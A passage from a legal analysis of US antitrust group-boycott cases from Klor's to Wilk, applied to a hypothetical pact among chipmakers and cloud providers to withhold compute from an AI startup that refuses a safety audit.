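According to the complaint, more than 200,000 people in northern Illinois had applied for gas heating and were still waiting because there was not enough gas. Such a shortage would make these cases harder to prove, because it gives a utility an innocent reason for refusing almost anybody. A cloud company short of chips would have the same reason, and S might need internal messages to show why it in particular got none.

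### What the Court decided about the burner

The trial court dismissed Radiant's complaint, and the appeals court affirmed. The appeals court saw no boycott or other per se violation in the facts alleged, so it required Radiant to show economic harm to the general public. It said the complaint had not shown that sales of gas burners in general had fallen appreciably, or that the public had lost a product "of over-all superiority".

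The Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion (*United States Reports, Volume 364*, 1961). It said that Radiant obviously could not sell its burners, "whatever may be their virtues", if buyers could not get gas for them. A conspiracy to refuse gas because the association had not approved the burner therefore belonged to the forbidden class that Black had described in Klor's. Radiant had to allege a violation and damage to itself, but not damage to the public.

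The case was still at the pleading stage, when a court assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. The association had not yet had a chance to prove that its tests were sound, that each utility had made its own decision, or that the burner was dangerous. *Radiant Burners* therefore did not establish that a safety seal backed by a refusal to supply is unlawful regardless of the evidence.

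It is also unclear how much of the complaint the ruling depends on. The key passage mentions only that the utilities refused gas for lack of approval, not the biased tests or the competitors on the committee. If those allegations were unnecessary, then version C of the worked example, in which suppliers agree to serve only certified developers, would be unlawful even if the certifying body were perfectly fair. But the complaint did contain them, so the Court had no reason to consider a complaint without them. The narrower reading, that the ruling depends on those allegations, is probably better, though S's lawyers could still fairly point out that the Court chose to base its reasoning on the refusal.

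Nothing in the Court's opinion would have stopped the association from testing burners, publishing the results and telling households which ones it trusted. A body that rated AI developers and let suppliers decide for themselves, as in version D, would be in a much better legal position than one whose ratings the suppliers had agreed to enforce.

Radiant's win in the Supreme Court only allowed it to continue its lawsuit. More than a year later, the case was back in the trial court as *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. American Gas Association* (1962), against more utilities and manufacturers from several states. An AI developer without chips might go out of business before a lawsuit that long ended.

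### Severed telephone lines in Dallas

Harold Silver had two securities firms in Dallas, neither of which belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. They traded over the counter, directly with other dealers rather than on an exchange, so they needed to hear quickly what others were offering. Silver arranged private telephone lines to other firms, including the trading desks of ten Exchange members. The Exchange required members to get its approval for such lines, and in the summer of 1958 it gave temporary approval for most of them.

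In February 1959, the Exchange rejected the lines without notifying Silver and told its members to disconnect them. It also stopped the ticker service that gave him share prices from the trading floor. Silver telephoned, wrote letters and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials repeatedly told him that the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. One of his firms soon stopped operating, by his account because of the disconnection, and the other continued on a much smaller scale.

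In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court said that cutting the telephone lines between the Exchange's members and Silver's firms would plainly have been a per se violation "had it occurred in a context free from other federal regulation". The Exchange and its members had together deprived the firms of a service they needed to compete effectively. The members had never met to discuss Silver, but they had promised to obey the Exchange's orders when they joined it, and the Court held that agreeing in advance to possible future restraints does not excuse them.

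That point is awkward for any compute pact with a certifying body. Cloud companies X, Y and Z might join the pact, promise to follow the body's decisions, and first hear of S when the body tells them to cut it off. Under *Silver*, that promise could be the agreement S needs to prove.

The case was difficult because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, passed after the abuses of the 1920s, left much of the policing of securities markets to the exchanges themselves. An exchange had to have rules for disciplining members whose conduct was "inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade". Members who dealt with unreliable outsiders could harm investors and damage confidence in the market, so the Court accepted that rules about telephone lines to outsiders were a proper part of this policing. The appeals court had concluded that the Sherman Act did not apply because the exchange had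 authority to make such rules.

The Supreme Court disagreed. The 1934 Act contained no express exemption from antitrust law. The Securities and Exchange Commission could ask for changes to an exchange's rules but could not review how the exchange applied them to someone like Silver, so the regulatory scheme had no check on an exchange that used its rules to injure competition unnecessarily. The Court decided that the Act could justify a boycott only as far as the boycott was necessary to achieve the Act's aims, and that the rule of reason was flexible enough to give exchanges some "breathing space".

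### Why a hearing mattered to the Exchange

The Exchange lost because it had not told Silver what he was accused of or let him reply. The Court could think of no purpose of the 1934 Act that this secrecy served. If the Exchange had to state its reasons, it would be less likely to make accusations it could not support, and the outsider might be able to correct mistaken information. A later court could also tell more easily whether the Exchange had been protecting investors or just its members.

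The Exchange objected that explaining itself could expose it and its informants to defamation suits. The Court answered that the law already gave such communications some protection, and that the Exchange could limit a hearing to the parties and necessary witnesses. It also had no doubt that the Exchange could hold one quickly enough to prevent injury to investors. A body that certified AI developers would have much the same concerns, because it might rely on confidential reports of dangerous behaviour and want to act within days. It could use the Court's answers as a partial guide to being fair without publishing everything.

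It would be a mistake to conclude that a fair hearing makes a boycott lawful. The Court said explicitly that its point was not that the antitrust laws themselves required notice and a hearing. By denying them, the Exchange had gone beyond its authority under the 1934 Act, and so could not use that Act as a justification. N and M could give S a scrupulous hearing, but unless Congress had told chipmakers to police AI developers, they would not have the kind of justification that the hearing might have preserved for the Exchange. (A voluntary accord with the White House would probably not be a substitute, since the Court was reconciling two Acts of Congress.)

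The official summary of the decision leaves suppliers a little more room to defend a boycott. It describes the disconnection as a per se violation "absent any justification derived from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" suggest that something other than a statute might justify a boycott, but the summary gives no example, and suppliers would have to persuade a court that AI safety qualifies as a justification.

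The Court also left open what standard judges should apply when an exchange has given a proper hearing, such as whether it acted arbitrarily, reasonably or in good faith. That question would matter most to a safety body with good procedures. The Exchange had disclosed most of its reasons during the lawsuit, but the Court declined to assess them. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Harlan, dissented and called the majority's answer "both unsatisfactory and incomplete". He thought it had turned a dispute about how two statutes fit together into one about due process. But he agreed that cutting the lines would have violated the Sherman Act in an ordinary commercial setting.

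### The Chevrolet dealers and the discounters

By 1960 some discount stores and referral services in Los Angeles were advertising bargain prices on new Chevrolets. They got the cars from about a dozen of the area's 85 franchised Chevrolet dealers. Under a typical arrangement, a discounter sent a customer to a dealer, who charged no more than $250 above cost and paid the discounter $50. These arrangements accounted for only about 2,000 of the 100,000 new Chevrolets sold in the area that year, but one dealer attributed as much as a quarter of its sales to them.

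The other dealers complained that they were losing customers and that General Motors required them to do free warranty work on cars the discounters had helped to sell. One of their associations asked a local Chevrolet manager for help in the summer of 1960. When no help came, its members agreed in November to flood General Motors with letters and telegrams, and hundreds arrived. General Motors then spoke to every dealer in the area, and by mid-January each had promised to stop doing business with discounters.

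The evidence in *United States v. General Motors* (1966) shows why dealers needed to coordinate to stop selling through discount houses. One dealer told the local manager and a fellow dealer that he would be reluctant to give up such a good account without assurance that another Chevrolet dealer would not pick it up immediately. Another delayed his decision for a week to make sure that most of the others had stopped. General Motors explained in an internal memo that it had talked to all the dealers so that each would know the others were having the same conversation.

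Three dealers' associations then helped to enforce the promises. Each contributed $5,000 towards a private investigator, who tried to buy Chevrolets from discounters and taped the conversations. General Motors confronted the dealers who had supplied the cars, and those dealers bought the cars back, sometimes at a substantial loss. By the spring of 1961 the discounters' sales of new Chevrolets seem to have stopped.

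A criminal trial ended in acquittals. In the government's civil case, the trial judge found that the companies had acted in parallel, each in its own interest, without an agreement. The Supreme Court reversed, calling the campaign "a classic conspiracy in restraint of trade". It held that the government did not need to prove an explicit agreement, because the defendants had worked together so closely to plan and carry out the campaign. It made no difference that each had a lawful interest of its own.

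A supplier in a compute pact would be in much the same position as the reluctant dealer. If cloud X refuses to serve S and cloud Y serves it instead, X loses revenue without making anyone safer. X will therefore want to know what Y intends to do, and once they exchange assurances, they may well have made the agreement that Section 1 requires for a violation. This problem arises even in version D, in which suppliers are supposed to decide alone. Any scheme to catch smaller clouds reselling compute to S would also look rather like the associations' test purchases.

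### Motives and the contract defence

General Motors said it was enforcing a clause in its dealer agreements that barred dealers from opening a new sales location without approval. It argued that selling through a discounter amounted to opening one. The Court did not decide whether the clause went that far, or whether General Motors could have enforced it alone. It said that what the company might have done separately with each dealer was "beside the point", because the company had combined with the dealers and their associations. The case therefore leaves open whether a chipmaker could lawfully put safety terms in its own sales contracts and enforce them without consulting anyone.

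The Court held that eliminating discounters from the market by joint action was a per se violation. It said more broadly that when businesses act together to cut off another firm's supply of goods for resale, courts "need not inquire into the economic motivation" behind their conduct. The businesses could not defend such a combination by arguing that it protected profit margins or a system of distribution, or that its target was committing a legal wrong.

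This comes closer than anything else in the four decisions to rejecting a justification that the defendants had actually put forward. The dealers' grievance about free warranty work had some merit, and the Court gave it no weight. But the grievance was commercial, and the Court was speaking of economic motives. The Court also found that the campaign necessarily involved a substantial restraint on price competition, since the discounters advertised lower prices and some buyers had found them. It could probably have condemned the campaign on that ground alone, without a general statement about boycotts. Harlan concurred only in the result.

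### How far the decisions support the slogan

In 1946 the trial court let AP's members keep refusing to supply non-members once their admission rules were fair, and none of the four later decisions suggests that it was wrong. The slogan that group boycotts are illegal per se must therefore be narrower than it sounds, although the Supreme Court did not explain in these years how to tell a forbidden boycott from an acceptable condition of membership.

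In each case, the boycotted firm competed with at least one participant in the boycott. Klor's competed with Broadway-Hale, Radiant with some of the burner manufacturers, and the discounters with the franchised dealers. Silver's firms competed with members of the Exchange, who handled more than half of all over-the-counter trading by value in fiscal 1961. The suppliers who actually withheld the goods often had no quarrel with the victim. General Electric, for example, had little to gain if Klor's closed, unlike its alleged partner Broadway-Hale, which had a store next door.

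On that view, a lot depends on who joins the compute pact. Clouds X, Y and Z own all or part of two signatories, so S could argue that its competitors had helped cut it off. It could argue the same in version A, where the signatories themselves pressure the suppliers. A pact between N and M alone would be harder to bring under these cases if neither chipmaker developed models or had a stake in a company that did. S could still cite the Court's general statements about boycotts and motives, but not a decision from this period in which every member of the group was indifferent to the victim's success.

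These cases also leave open whether safety can justify a boycott. The Court came closest to hearing that a boycott protected the public from harm in the Exchange's reasons for disconnecting Silver, which went unexamined, and the gas association's tests, which went undefended. In neither case did it rule on whether the boycott protected the public or whether that would have been a defence. In 1985 and 1986 it read *Klor's* and *Silver* more narrowly than S's lawyers would like.

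## 1985 and 1986: the per se rule is narrowed

In 1985 the Supreme Court considered which group boycotts are illegal per se, in a case about office-supply rebates worth roughly $10,000 a year. In 1986 it declined to apply the per se rule to a group of dentists, but still ruled against them. Both decisions make a compute pact easier to defend than the cases of 1959 to 1966 suggest. They probably help less than the pact's organisers would hope, because the 1985 exception covers only groups without much market power.

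### The stationers' cooperative

Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply shops in the Pacific Northwest. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, non-member retailers could buy from it at the same price as members. But at the end of each year it distributed its profits to members as a percentage of their purchases, so members effectively paid less. It also ran warehouses, which allowed small shops to promise goods at short notice without stocking them.

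Pacific Stationery & Printing had been a member since 1958. It was both a wholesaler and a retailer, and its sales of $7.6 million in fiscal 1978 were larger than the cooperative's $5.8 million. In 1974 the cooperative barred members from doing both kinds of business but exempted Pacific as an existing member. A controlling stake in Pacific changed hands in 1977, and the new owners did not officially tell the directors, which apparently broke another bylaw. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific without giving it a reason, a warning or a hearing. Pacific thought the members were punishing it for its wholesale business. The cooperative said the reason was the unreported change of ownership. The minutes of the directors' meeting do not make the reason clear.

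Pacific sued in 1980. The trial court applied the rule of reason and ruled for Northwest because Pacific had shown possible damage to itself but none to competition. The appeals court reversed. A federal law against price discrimination, the Robinson-Patman Act, lets cooperatives pay this kind of rebate, and the appeals court took that as permission for cooperatives to regulate themselves. Their conduct would then normally be judged under the rule of reason, but the court read *Silver*, the stock exchange case, as denying that treatment to any group that acted without fair procedures. Because Pacific had received no hearing, the court held that its expulsion was unlawful per se.

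At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery and Printing Co.* (1985), Pacific's lawyer, Joseph Bauer, agreed that his client had prospered since its expulsion and could compete without membership. He compared Pacific to a marathon runner whom the other runners push off the track, but who gets back on and perhaps wins. When one justice suggested that the others had merely declined to invite the runner to dinner, Bauer said they had put three-pound weights in his shoes.

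### What the forbidden boycotts had in common

All seven justices who took part ruled for Northwest. Justice William Brennan's opinion did not overrule any of the earlier boycott cases. It conceded that the boundaries of the forbidden category were "far from certain" and then, as the U.S. Supreme Court had not done before, listed what the condemned boycotts had tended to share:

- Firms had acted jointly to disadvantage competitors, either by refusing to deal with them or by persuading or coercing suppliers or customers to refuse.
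- The boycott had often cut the victim off from a supply, facility or market that it needed in order to compete.
- The boycotting firms had frequently held a dominant position in the market.
- The defendants had generally had no plausible argument that the boycott would increase efficiency and make the market more competitive.

Brennan added that a boycott need not have all of these features for the per se rule to apply, but he did not say how many are enough or whether any is essential. *Klor's*, the case of the San Francisco appliance shop, suggests that dominance may not be essential, because Brennan cited it as an example of the first feature but not as one of a dominant group.

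The fourth feature probably changed the law most. The Court had said in *Klor's* that allegations of reasonableness had never saved a boycott. After 1985, defendants had a good chance of a full hearing under the rule of reason if the judge found their efficiency justification plausible. This makes the per se rule harder to apply, since it is meant to spare courts that kind of inquiry. At oral argument, a justice had asked the government's lawyer whether trial judges would have to hold a "mini-rule of reason trial" to decide whether to apply the rule of reason. She replied that a "quick look" at the conduct would often be enough, but conceded that some cases would need a longer inquiry.

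Startup S could easily show the second and third features, since it needs compute to train models and chipmakers N and M dominate the supply of chips. Suppliers would therefore concentrate on the fourth. Preventing a catastrophe may be a good reason for the agreement, but it is not obviously an argument about efficiency. Suppliers would do better to argue that the safety terms make the market work better, for instance because businesses buy more AI services when they can trust the audits.

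### Market power or exclusive access

Brennan then had to decide whether expelling a member from a buying cooperative is a per se illegal boycott. Cooperatives like Northwest generally lower costs and help small shops compete with bigger ones. Pacific did not object to the cooperative's existence, since it wanted to be readmitted. Cooperatives also need rules. Requiring members to report a change of ownership, for example, may help a cooperative judge whether they can pay their bills.

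The Court therefore rejected the assumption that expulsion nearly always harms competition. It ruled that a plaintiff who wants the per se rule must first show that the cooperative has either market power or "exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". Pacific had relied so heavily on the missing hearing that it had not alleged either. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to review the trial judge's conclusion that the expulsion was lawful under the rule of reason.

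The two conditions are alternatives, so a group with a modest share of sales might still meet the second one. Suppose several small cloud providers together owned the only facility that could run a safety test that developers had to pass before selling their models. The providers might not have market power over compute, but they would have exclusive access to something essential.

Even if a court treated a compute pact as generously as a buying cooperative, the suppliers would have trouble arguing both that their threat to withhold chips is effective and that they stay below the threshold. The threat will persuade S to accept the audit term only if S cannot easily get chips elsewhere, and in that case the suppliers almost certainly have market power or control something essential. Suppliers with 10% of the market could probably stay below the threshold, but S could ignore them.

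Northwest had kept selling to Pacific but denied it equal terms. The Court said in a footnote that unequal terms might still justify the per se rule if they put a competitor at "a severe competitive disadvantage", so charging non-signatories five times the price for compute would not necessarily be safer than refusing to serve them. Pacific also claimed that the ownership rule was a pretext. In another footnote, the Court said that such a motive could be "more troubling" but that courts should assess it under the rule of reason. If S had emails showing that the clouds cared more about its low prices than about its audits, they would help S to win under the rule of reason, but they would not replace proof of market power or exclusive access.

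### Why a hearing makes no difference

The appeals court had made the case depend on procedure, and the Supreme Court rejected this approach. A hearing cannot make an expulsion lawful if it is a per se violation. Antitrust law also does not require joint ventures to give anyone a hearing, so the lack of one cannot make an otherwise lawful expulsion illegal.

The Court explained that *Silver* was different because Congress had given stock exchanges the job of disciplining their members. The provision on cooperatives' rebates only exempted those rebates from a ban on price discrimination. It gave cooperatives no policing duties, so the Court had nothing to reconcile with the Sherman Act.

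Justice William Rehnquist had anticipated this at oral argument. He asked Bauer whether the expulsion would have been any less of a refusal to deal if the members had held elaborate hearings and reached the same result. Bauer replied that they would not have, because a hearing would have shown that Pacific's new owner started buying his shares before the reporting rule existed. This is a sensible reason to hold hearings, but it has nothing to do with competition. Bauer also argued that a group that expels someone without explanation probably has something to hide. The Court held only that a lack of procedures cannot decide the antitrust question, so a plaintiff might still be able to use it as evidence of motive.

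The ruling soon affected a product certification case, *Moore v. Boating Industry Associations*. A jury had found boating trade associations liable because they ran a certification programme without fair procedures, and the Seventh Circuit had upheld the verdict. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of the stationers' case. The appeals court then found insufficient evidence of a boycott, of any competition between the plaintiffs and the trailer manufacturers in the associations, or of an anticompetitive purpose. This would be somewhat reassuring to a body that certified AI developers, because a careless or hurried decision about S would not violate antitrust law for that reason alone.

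### The dentists and their x-rays

In the 1970s, dental insurers tried to hold down costs by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment. To check what a patient needed, they asked dentists to send x-rays with the claim forms. Some dentists saw this as a threat to their independence and income. The Indiana Dental Association, which included about 85% of the state's dentists, persuaded many of them to pledge not to send x-rays. It later became less enthusiastic because it feared antitrust liability, and in 1979 it accepted an FTC order to stop.

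Some dentists had already decided to continue without the association. In 1976 they founded the Indiana Federation of Dentists, called it a union in the hope of escaping antitrust law, and adopted a "work rule" against submitting x-rays to insurers. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly every dental specialist in the Anderson area and about 67% of dentists in and around Lafayette. The FTC ordered the Federation to drop the rule. An appeals court threw out the order, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously restored it in *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986).

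Justice Byron White wrote that the dentists' rule resembled a group boycott, since they had jointly refused to deal on particular terms. But he declined to force it into "the 'boycott' pigeonhole". Citing the stationers' case, he said that courts had generally applied the per se approach only when firms with market power boycotted their suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. The dentists were refusing to send x-rays, not trying to isolate a competitor.

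White's description is close to version A of the worked example, in which the five signatory developers press their suppliers to drop S, a competitor. It fits version B much less well. There, N and M refuse to sell to S, a potential customer, because they want it to accept an audit, not to stop buying from a rival chipmaker. They might also refuse to sell to any cloud that serves S. That would pressure customers to isolate S, but S does not make chips, so it does not compete with N and M. Clouds X, Y and Z could not make the same argument as easily, because of their stakes in two signatories.

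White was also cautious because the Court had been slow to condemn professional associations' rules per se or to extend the per se approach to business relationships in which a practice's economic effect is not immediately obvious. Chipmakers are not a profession, but they could reasonably argue that no court has experience with compute pacts.

### Why the dentists lost anyway

The dentists still lost under the rule of reason. White wrote that applying it was not "a matter of any great difficulty". The dentists were competitors who had agreed to withhold a service their customers wanted, and they could justify this only by showing some benefit to competition, such as a more efficient market. White saw no credible argument that making information more expensive for insurers had such a benefit.

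The Federation objected that the FTC had neither defined a market nor proved that the dentists had power in it. The Court answered that courts look at market power to judge whether an agreement could do real harm, and that the FTC had found harm that had already happened. For years, insurers around Anderson and Lafayette had been unable to get x-rays with claim forms and had to use more expensive methods, such as visiting dentists' offices. If S could show that the refusal of compute had deprived customers of AI services they wanted, it could use the same reasoning and might avoid a long dispute between economists over how to define the market for chips.

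The Federation also pointed out that the FTC had not shown that anyone paid more for dental care because of the rule. The Court thought such proof unnecessary. It also said the dentists were not entitled to decide for their customers whether x-rays were useful. If x-rays were useless to insurers, the insurers would presumably find that out and stop asking for them.

### The patient-care argument

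The dentists' main justification was that x-rays alone are not enough to decide what treatment a patient needs. An insurer that relied on them might refuse to pay for necessary work, and the patient would suffer. The Court rejected this as a matter of law. The dentists were in effect arguing that customers who got the information they wanted would make unwise and even dangerous choices, and the Court had already rejected that kind of argument from a society of engineers. Quoting its opinion in the engineers' case, it called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

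White also found the argument weak on the facts. Insurers compete for the business of employers and unions, so they have some reason to care whether patients are satisfied with their treatment. Only a licensed dentist working for the insurer, not a clerk, could recommend refusing a claim on the basis of an x-ray. The Federation's experts said that x-rays were generally insufficient for a diagnosis, and the FTC's experts said that they were useful. Nobody had identified a patient harmed by the insurers' reviews. One of the Federation's later founders had also told colleagues in a 1974 presentation that "the name of the game is money", which is unlikely to have helped its case.

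The Court said that even if concern for patients could justify this sort of restraint in some circumstances, the dentists' evidence did not support it, so the Court did not entirely rule out such a justification. Suppliers in a compute pact would want to use that opening, and they have one argument that the dentists lacked. The dentists wanted to protect patients from the choices of insurers acting on the patients' behalf. A dangerous AI system could harm people who never bought anything from S, and competition among insurers or cloud customers gives nobody much reason to protect those people. The safety argument is therefore stronger economically, but White's opinion contains no exception for harm to outsiders.

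Finally, the Federation argued that it was upholding an Indiana policy against letting insurers' clerks evaluate x-rays. The FTC found no such policy in state law. The Court added that such a policy would not have been a defense, because competitors may not collude to stop a practice merely because it is unlawful, as it had held in the dress manufacturers' case in 1941. Private collusion that serves a state's policy is immune only if the state actively supervises it. So if California required the audit that S had refused, N and M could not claim immunity for a joint boycott to enforce that requirement unless state officials actively supervised the boycott.

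### Appeals courts disagree about market power

The Supreme Court did not decide in either case whether a plaintiff must always prove market power for the per se rule to apply. In the stationers' case, it required market power or exclusive access when the boycott was an expulsion from a buying cooperative, but said that a boycott can be per se illegal without having every usual feature. In the dentists' case, it said that per se boycotts "generally" involve firms with market power. Federal appeals courts, whose rulings bind the trial courts in their regions, have answered the question in different ways.

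S's lawyers would probably most like the case brought by MM Steel, a steel distributor. Two salesmen founded it in 2011 after leaving Chapel, a distributor in Houston. The Fifth Circuit's *MM Steel, L.P. v. Reliance Steel & Aluminum Co* (2015) recounts that someone heard Chapel's president say, "if you don't have any steel, you can't sell any steel." Chapel and another distributor each told the steelmaker JSW to choose between them and MM. JSW stopped supplying MM despite a one-year contract, and MM closed in 2013. A jury awarded MM $52 million, which the trial court tripled.

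JSW argued that the per se rule did not apply, but the Fifth Circuit upheld the judgment against it. In a footnote, the court said that the need to show market power or exclusive access applied only to cooperatives and professional organisations, and the defendants were neither. The court said in another footnote that MM would probably have met a test based on dominance, access and efficiency anyway, so the first footnote may not have affected the outcome. Law360's *5th Circ. Steel Boycott Ruling Likely To Be Controversial* (2015) criticised the decision for setting a low bar for future plaintiffs and leaving manufacturers unsure when they could side with established customers.

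The Seventh Circuit also refused to require proof of a wider effect in *Denny's Marina, Incorporated v. Renfro Productions, Incorporated* (1993). A boat dealer had encouraged customers at boat shows to compare prices and then come to it for a lower one. Its competitors complained, and the organisers excluded it from two annual shows in Indianapolis. The trial judge wanted evidence of a potential effect on the whole central Indiana market. The Seventh Circuit replied that plaintiffs would then have to prove a rule-of-reason case to invoke the per se rule. But it classed the alleged conspiracy as price-fixing, which is per se illegal however small the conspirators are, so the decision only indirectly supports treating boycotts the same way.

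The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, has been stricter about when the per se rule applies, though not consistently. Two journalists challenged the membership rules of the Hollywood Foreign Press Association, which strictly limits admission and whose members get access to film stars. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Kjersti Flaa, et al v. Hollywood Foreign Press Assoc., et al* (2022). The law firm Severson summarises the ruling as holding that a boycott is a per se violation only if it cuts off access to something necessary, the group is dominant and the group has no plausible efficiency argument. The association did not qualify as dominant, and the film companies decided who met the stars.

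Two years later, in a case about professional swimmers, the Ninth Circuit (2024) wrote that "some or all" of those conditions would be enough. It also recognised that the per se rule could apply to agreements between competitors whose only purpose is to disadvantage the target. S would have difficulty proving that purpose unless it could show that the safety terms were a sham, because the pact's apparent purpose would be to get S to accept an audit.

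Market power is not always enough to trigger the per se rule, either. Raytheon and Hughes were the only makers of a certain air-to-air missile, and so the only buyers of a power supply made for it. When one supplier, Adaptive Power Solutions, raised its price from $2,750 to $3,900, Raytheon allegedly persuaded Hughes to join it in refusing to buy, to drive the supplier out of that business. The companies did not contest this for the purposes of their motion, but the Ninth Circuit still declined to apply the per se rule in *Adaptive Power Solutions, LLC v. Hughes Missile Systems Company* (1998). The two companies dominated the market and had left the supplier without customers, but the supplier was not their competitor.

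That is the best precedent here for a pact between N and M alone, since S is not their competitor. The missile makers also won under the rule of reason, because another manufacturer soon replaced the one they had driven out and any loss of competition was temporary. N and M could not count on the same result. If they refused chips to every developer that rejected the audit, any replacement for S would have to accept the audit too, and customers would permanently lose the option of choosing a developer that had not accepted it.

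## 1978 to 2021: safety and the public good as a defence

Supporters of a compute pact would say that it protects everyone, whereas most of the boycotts in the earlier cases protected somebody's income. Between 1978 and 2021, engineers, doctors, criminal defence lawyers and a college sports association each argued in federal court that their restraint on competition served the public. All of them eventually lost, although one appeals court gave the doctors a chance to prove that concern for their patients justified their boycott.

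### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who worked for clients on projects such as bridges, office buildings and factories. Until a client had chosen an engineer, the society's code of ethics forbade members to give the client any price information that would allow a comparison. The client was supposed to choose on background and reputation, then negotiate a fee, and start again with another engineer if they could not agree. If a client insisted on bids, members had to withdraw.

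The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts and defended the rule as a safety measure. It argued that good design requires expensive testing and calculation, and that engineers who had to win work with low bids would do less of it, producing structures that cost more to build and might be dangerous. The argument has some merit, because engineers' fees were about 5% of construction costs, while their decisions about systems and equipment accounted for 50% to 80% of the cost of a typical building. A client could easily save on the fee and lose more on the construction.

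In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge had been entitled to condemn the society's rule without deciding whether competition had led to bad engineering. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not admit every reasonable argument for a restraint. A court asks only whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. He gave the example of an English case of 1711, in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise removed a competitor for a while, but a court can count in its favour that it made bakeries easier to sell and so gave people more reason to build one up.

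The engineers could not point to anything similar. Their ban would protect the public only if it kept fees from falling, so by defending it on safety grounds they more or less admitted the harm.

Stevens accepted that low prices may lead to poor work, and that a careful client might decide not to ask for bids. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in roughly the Society's way. An engineer could also decide alone not to quote a price before understanding the job. But the Society's members could not lawfully agree to rule out bids for every client. In the worked example, cloud X may decide that startup S is too dangerous to serve, and a bank may decide not to buy from S. If X, Y and Z agree to cut S off, they make that decision for all of S's customers.

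Stevens reasoned that Congress had settled the safety question when it passed the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety and durability. Judges may not reopen the question, even if that assumption is occasionally wrong. He added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can cause serious harm if their makers are careless, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that thinks competition does not suit it can ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers had successfully done.

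Until 1968 the Society had allowed members to submit bids abroad wherever local law or practice required them, which weakened its argument that bidding endangers lives.

### What the engineers could still do

Stevens said that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" competition, and that the Society could ask the trial court to permit a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. Such a rule makes a market work better because clients can trust the prices they compare. AI developers could probably defend an agreement not to advertise a model as audited unless it had passed the audit. That agreement would not require anyone to refuse S chips.

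In a footnote, he added that courts had upheld safety-related restrictions on how a product is marketed, provided they did not harm competition and were ancillary to a main aim of keeping people safe or avoiding liability for the product. Chipmaker N might cite this if it put safety terms in its own sales contracts. A pact that drove S out of business would have trouble meeting the first condition.

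Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, thought Stevens had gone further than necessary. He was concerned that the majority had not left "enough elbowroom" for professional services (quoted in Vile's 2009 encyclopedia entry on the case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*). Blackmun wanted to leave open whether benefits other than more competition could ever justify a profession's rules. He still voted against the engineers, because their ban prevented a client from consulting several of them at once even if the client had given each one complete information about the project.

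The court order also barred the Society from publishing any opinion that competitive bidding was unethical, although the government conceded that the engineers could still lobby. The majority held that the First Amendment did not protect the Society from such an order. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented on that point. A court might similarly bar the organisers of an unlawful compute pact from declaring that it is irresponsible to supply non-signatories.

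### The doctors' boycott of chiropractors

Blackmun's concurrence became important in a dispute over chiropractic, a treatment based mainly on manipulating the spine. In 1963 the American Medical Association (AMA), to which nearly half of American doctors belonged, set up a Committee on Quackery whose stated mission was to contain and ultimately eliminate chiropractic. Principle 3 of the AMA's code of ethics barred doctors from associating professionally with anyone whose methods lacked a scientific basis, and in 1966 the AMA declared chiropractic an "unscientific cult". This made it unethical under the code for a doctor to refer a patient to a chiropractor, provide x-ray services for one or teach at a chiropractic college.

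Hospitals came under pressure too. The commission that accredited them told them that they would endanger their accreditation if they let chiropractors use their laboratories or x-ray equipment. One hospital gave this as a reason for turning down a chiropractor. A compute pact could work in much the same way, by certifying clouds and withdrawing the certificate of any that rented to S. (A trial judge later found that the commission had acted independently of the AMA's boycott, and dismissed it from the case.)

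Five chiropractors had sued in 1976. The two professions spent much of the eight-week first trial attacking each other's science and greed, and the jury found for the doctors. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), the Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial because the judge's instructions had let jurors weigh the doctors' good intentions against the loss of competition.

The court agreed with the doctors that the per se rule should not apply. A medical ethics rule about scientific method was too novel and delicate for that, and the boycott was not a means of enforcing something like a price-fixing agreement. It then distinguished three possible motives. The doctors might have wanted more money, or to protect the public from chiropractic in general, or to protect their own patients. Only the last could excuse them. If the chiropractors showed that the boycott had restricted competition,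 the doctors would have to prove that:

1. they were genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of each of their own patients;
2. the concern was objectively reasonable;
3. it was their dominant motive for adopting and enforcing Principle 3;
4. they could not have adequately satisfied it in a way that restricted competition less.

The Seventh Circuit drew this defence from Blackmun's concurrence and from the Supreme Court's hints that professions might sometimes deserve different treatment, but kept it narrow. Citing the dress manufacturers' case, the court said that a doctor's concern for people other than the doctor's own patients, "however genuine and well-informed", did not justify economic measures against chiropractors. It added that doctors who thought chiropractic dangerous could take their evidence to a legislature.

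Suppliers in a compute pact would struggle to use this defence, even if a court extended it beyond the professions. A cloud company might argue that it was protecting customers whose data sat on the same machines as S's models, and those customers somewhat resemble patients. But most concern about S would be for strangers, and the court had said that concern for strangers was no excuse.

### Why the patient-care defence failed

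At the second trial the chiropractors dropped their claim for damages and asked only for an injunction. The judge, sitting without a jury, found that the AMA had been genuinely concerned about scientific method, though she had doubts, and that this concern had been its main motive, though she also saw evidence of economic motives. The defence failed on the other two elements, and the Seventh Circuit upheld her decision in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990).

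The Committee on Quackery had plenty of material suggesting that chiropractic was unscientific. It also had evidence that chiropractors were better than doctors at treating some problems, such as back injuries, but its members did not consider that evidence with open minds. Some of the AMA's own evidence suggested that a boycott of the whole profession, even if once reasonable, had stopped being reasonable before it ended in 1980. The AMA offered no evidence that a milder method, such as public education, would have been inadequate.

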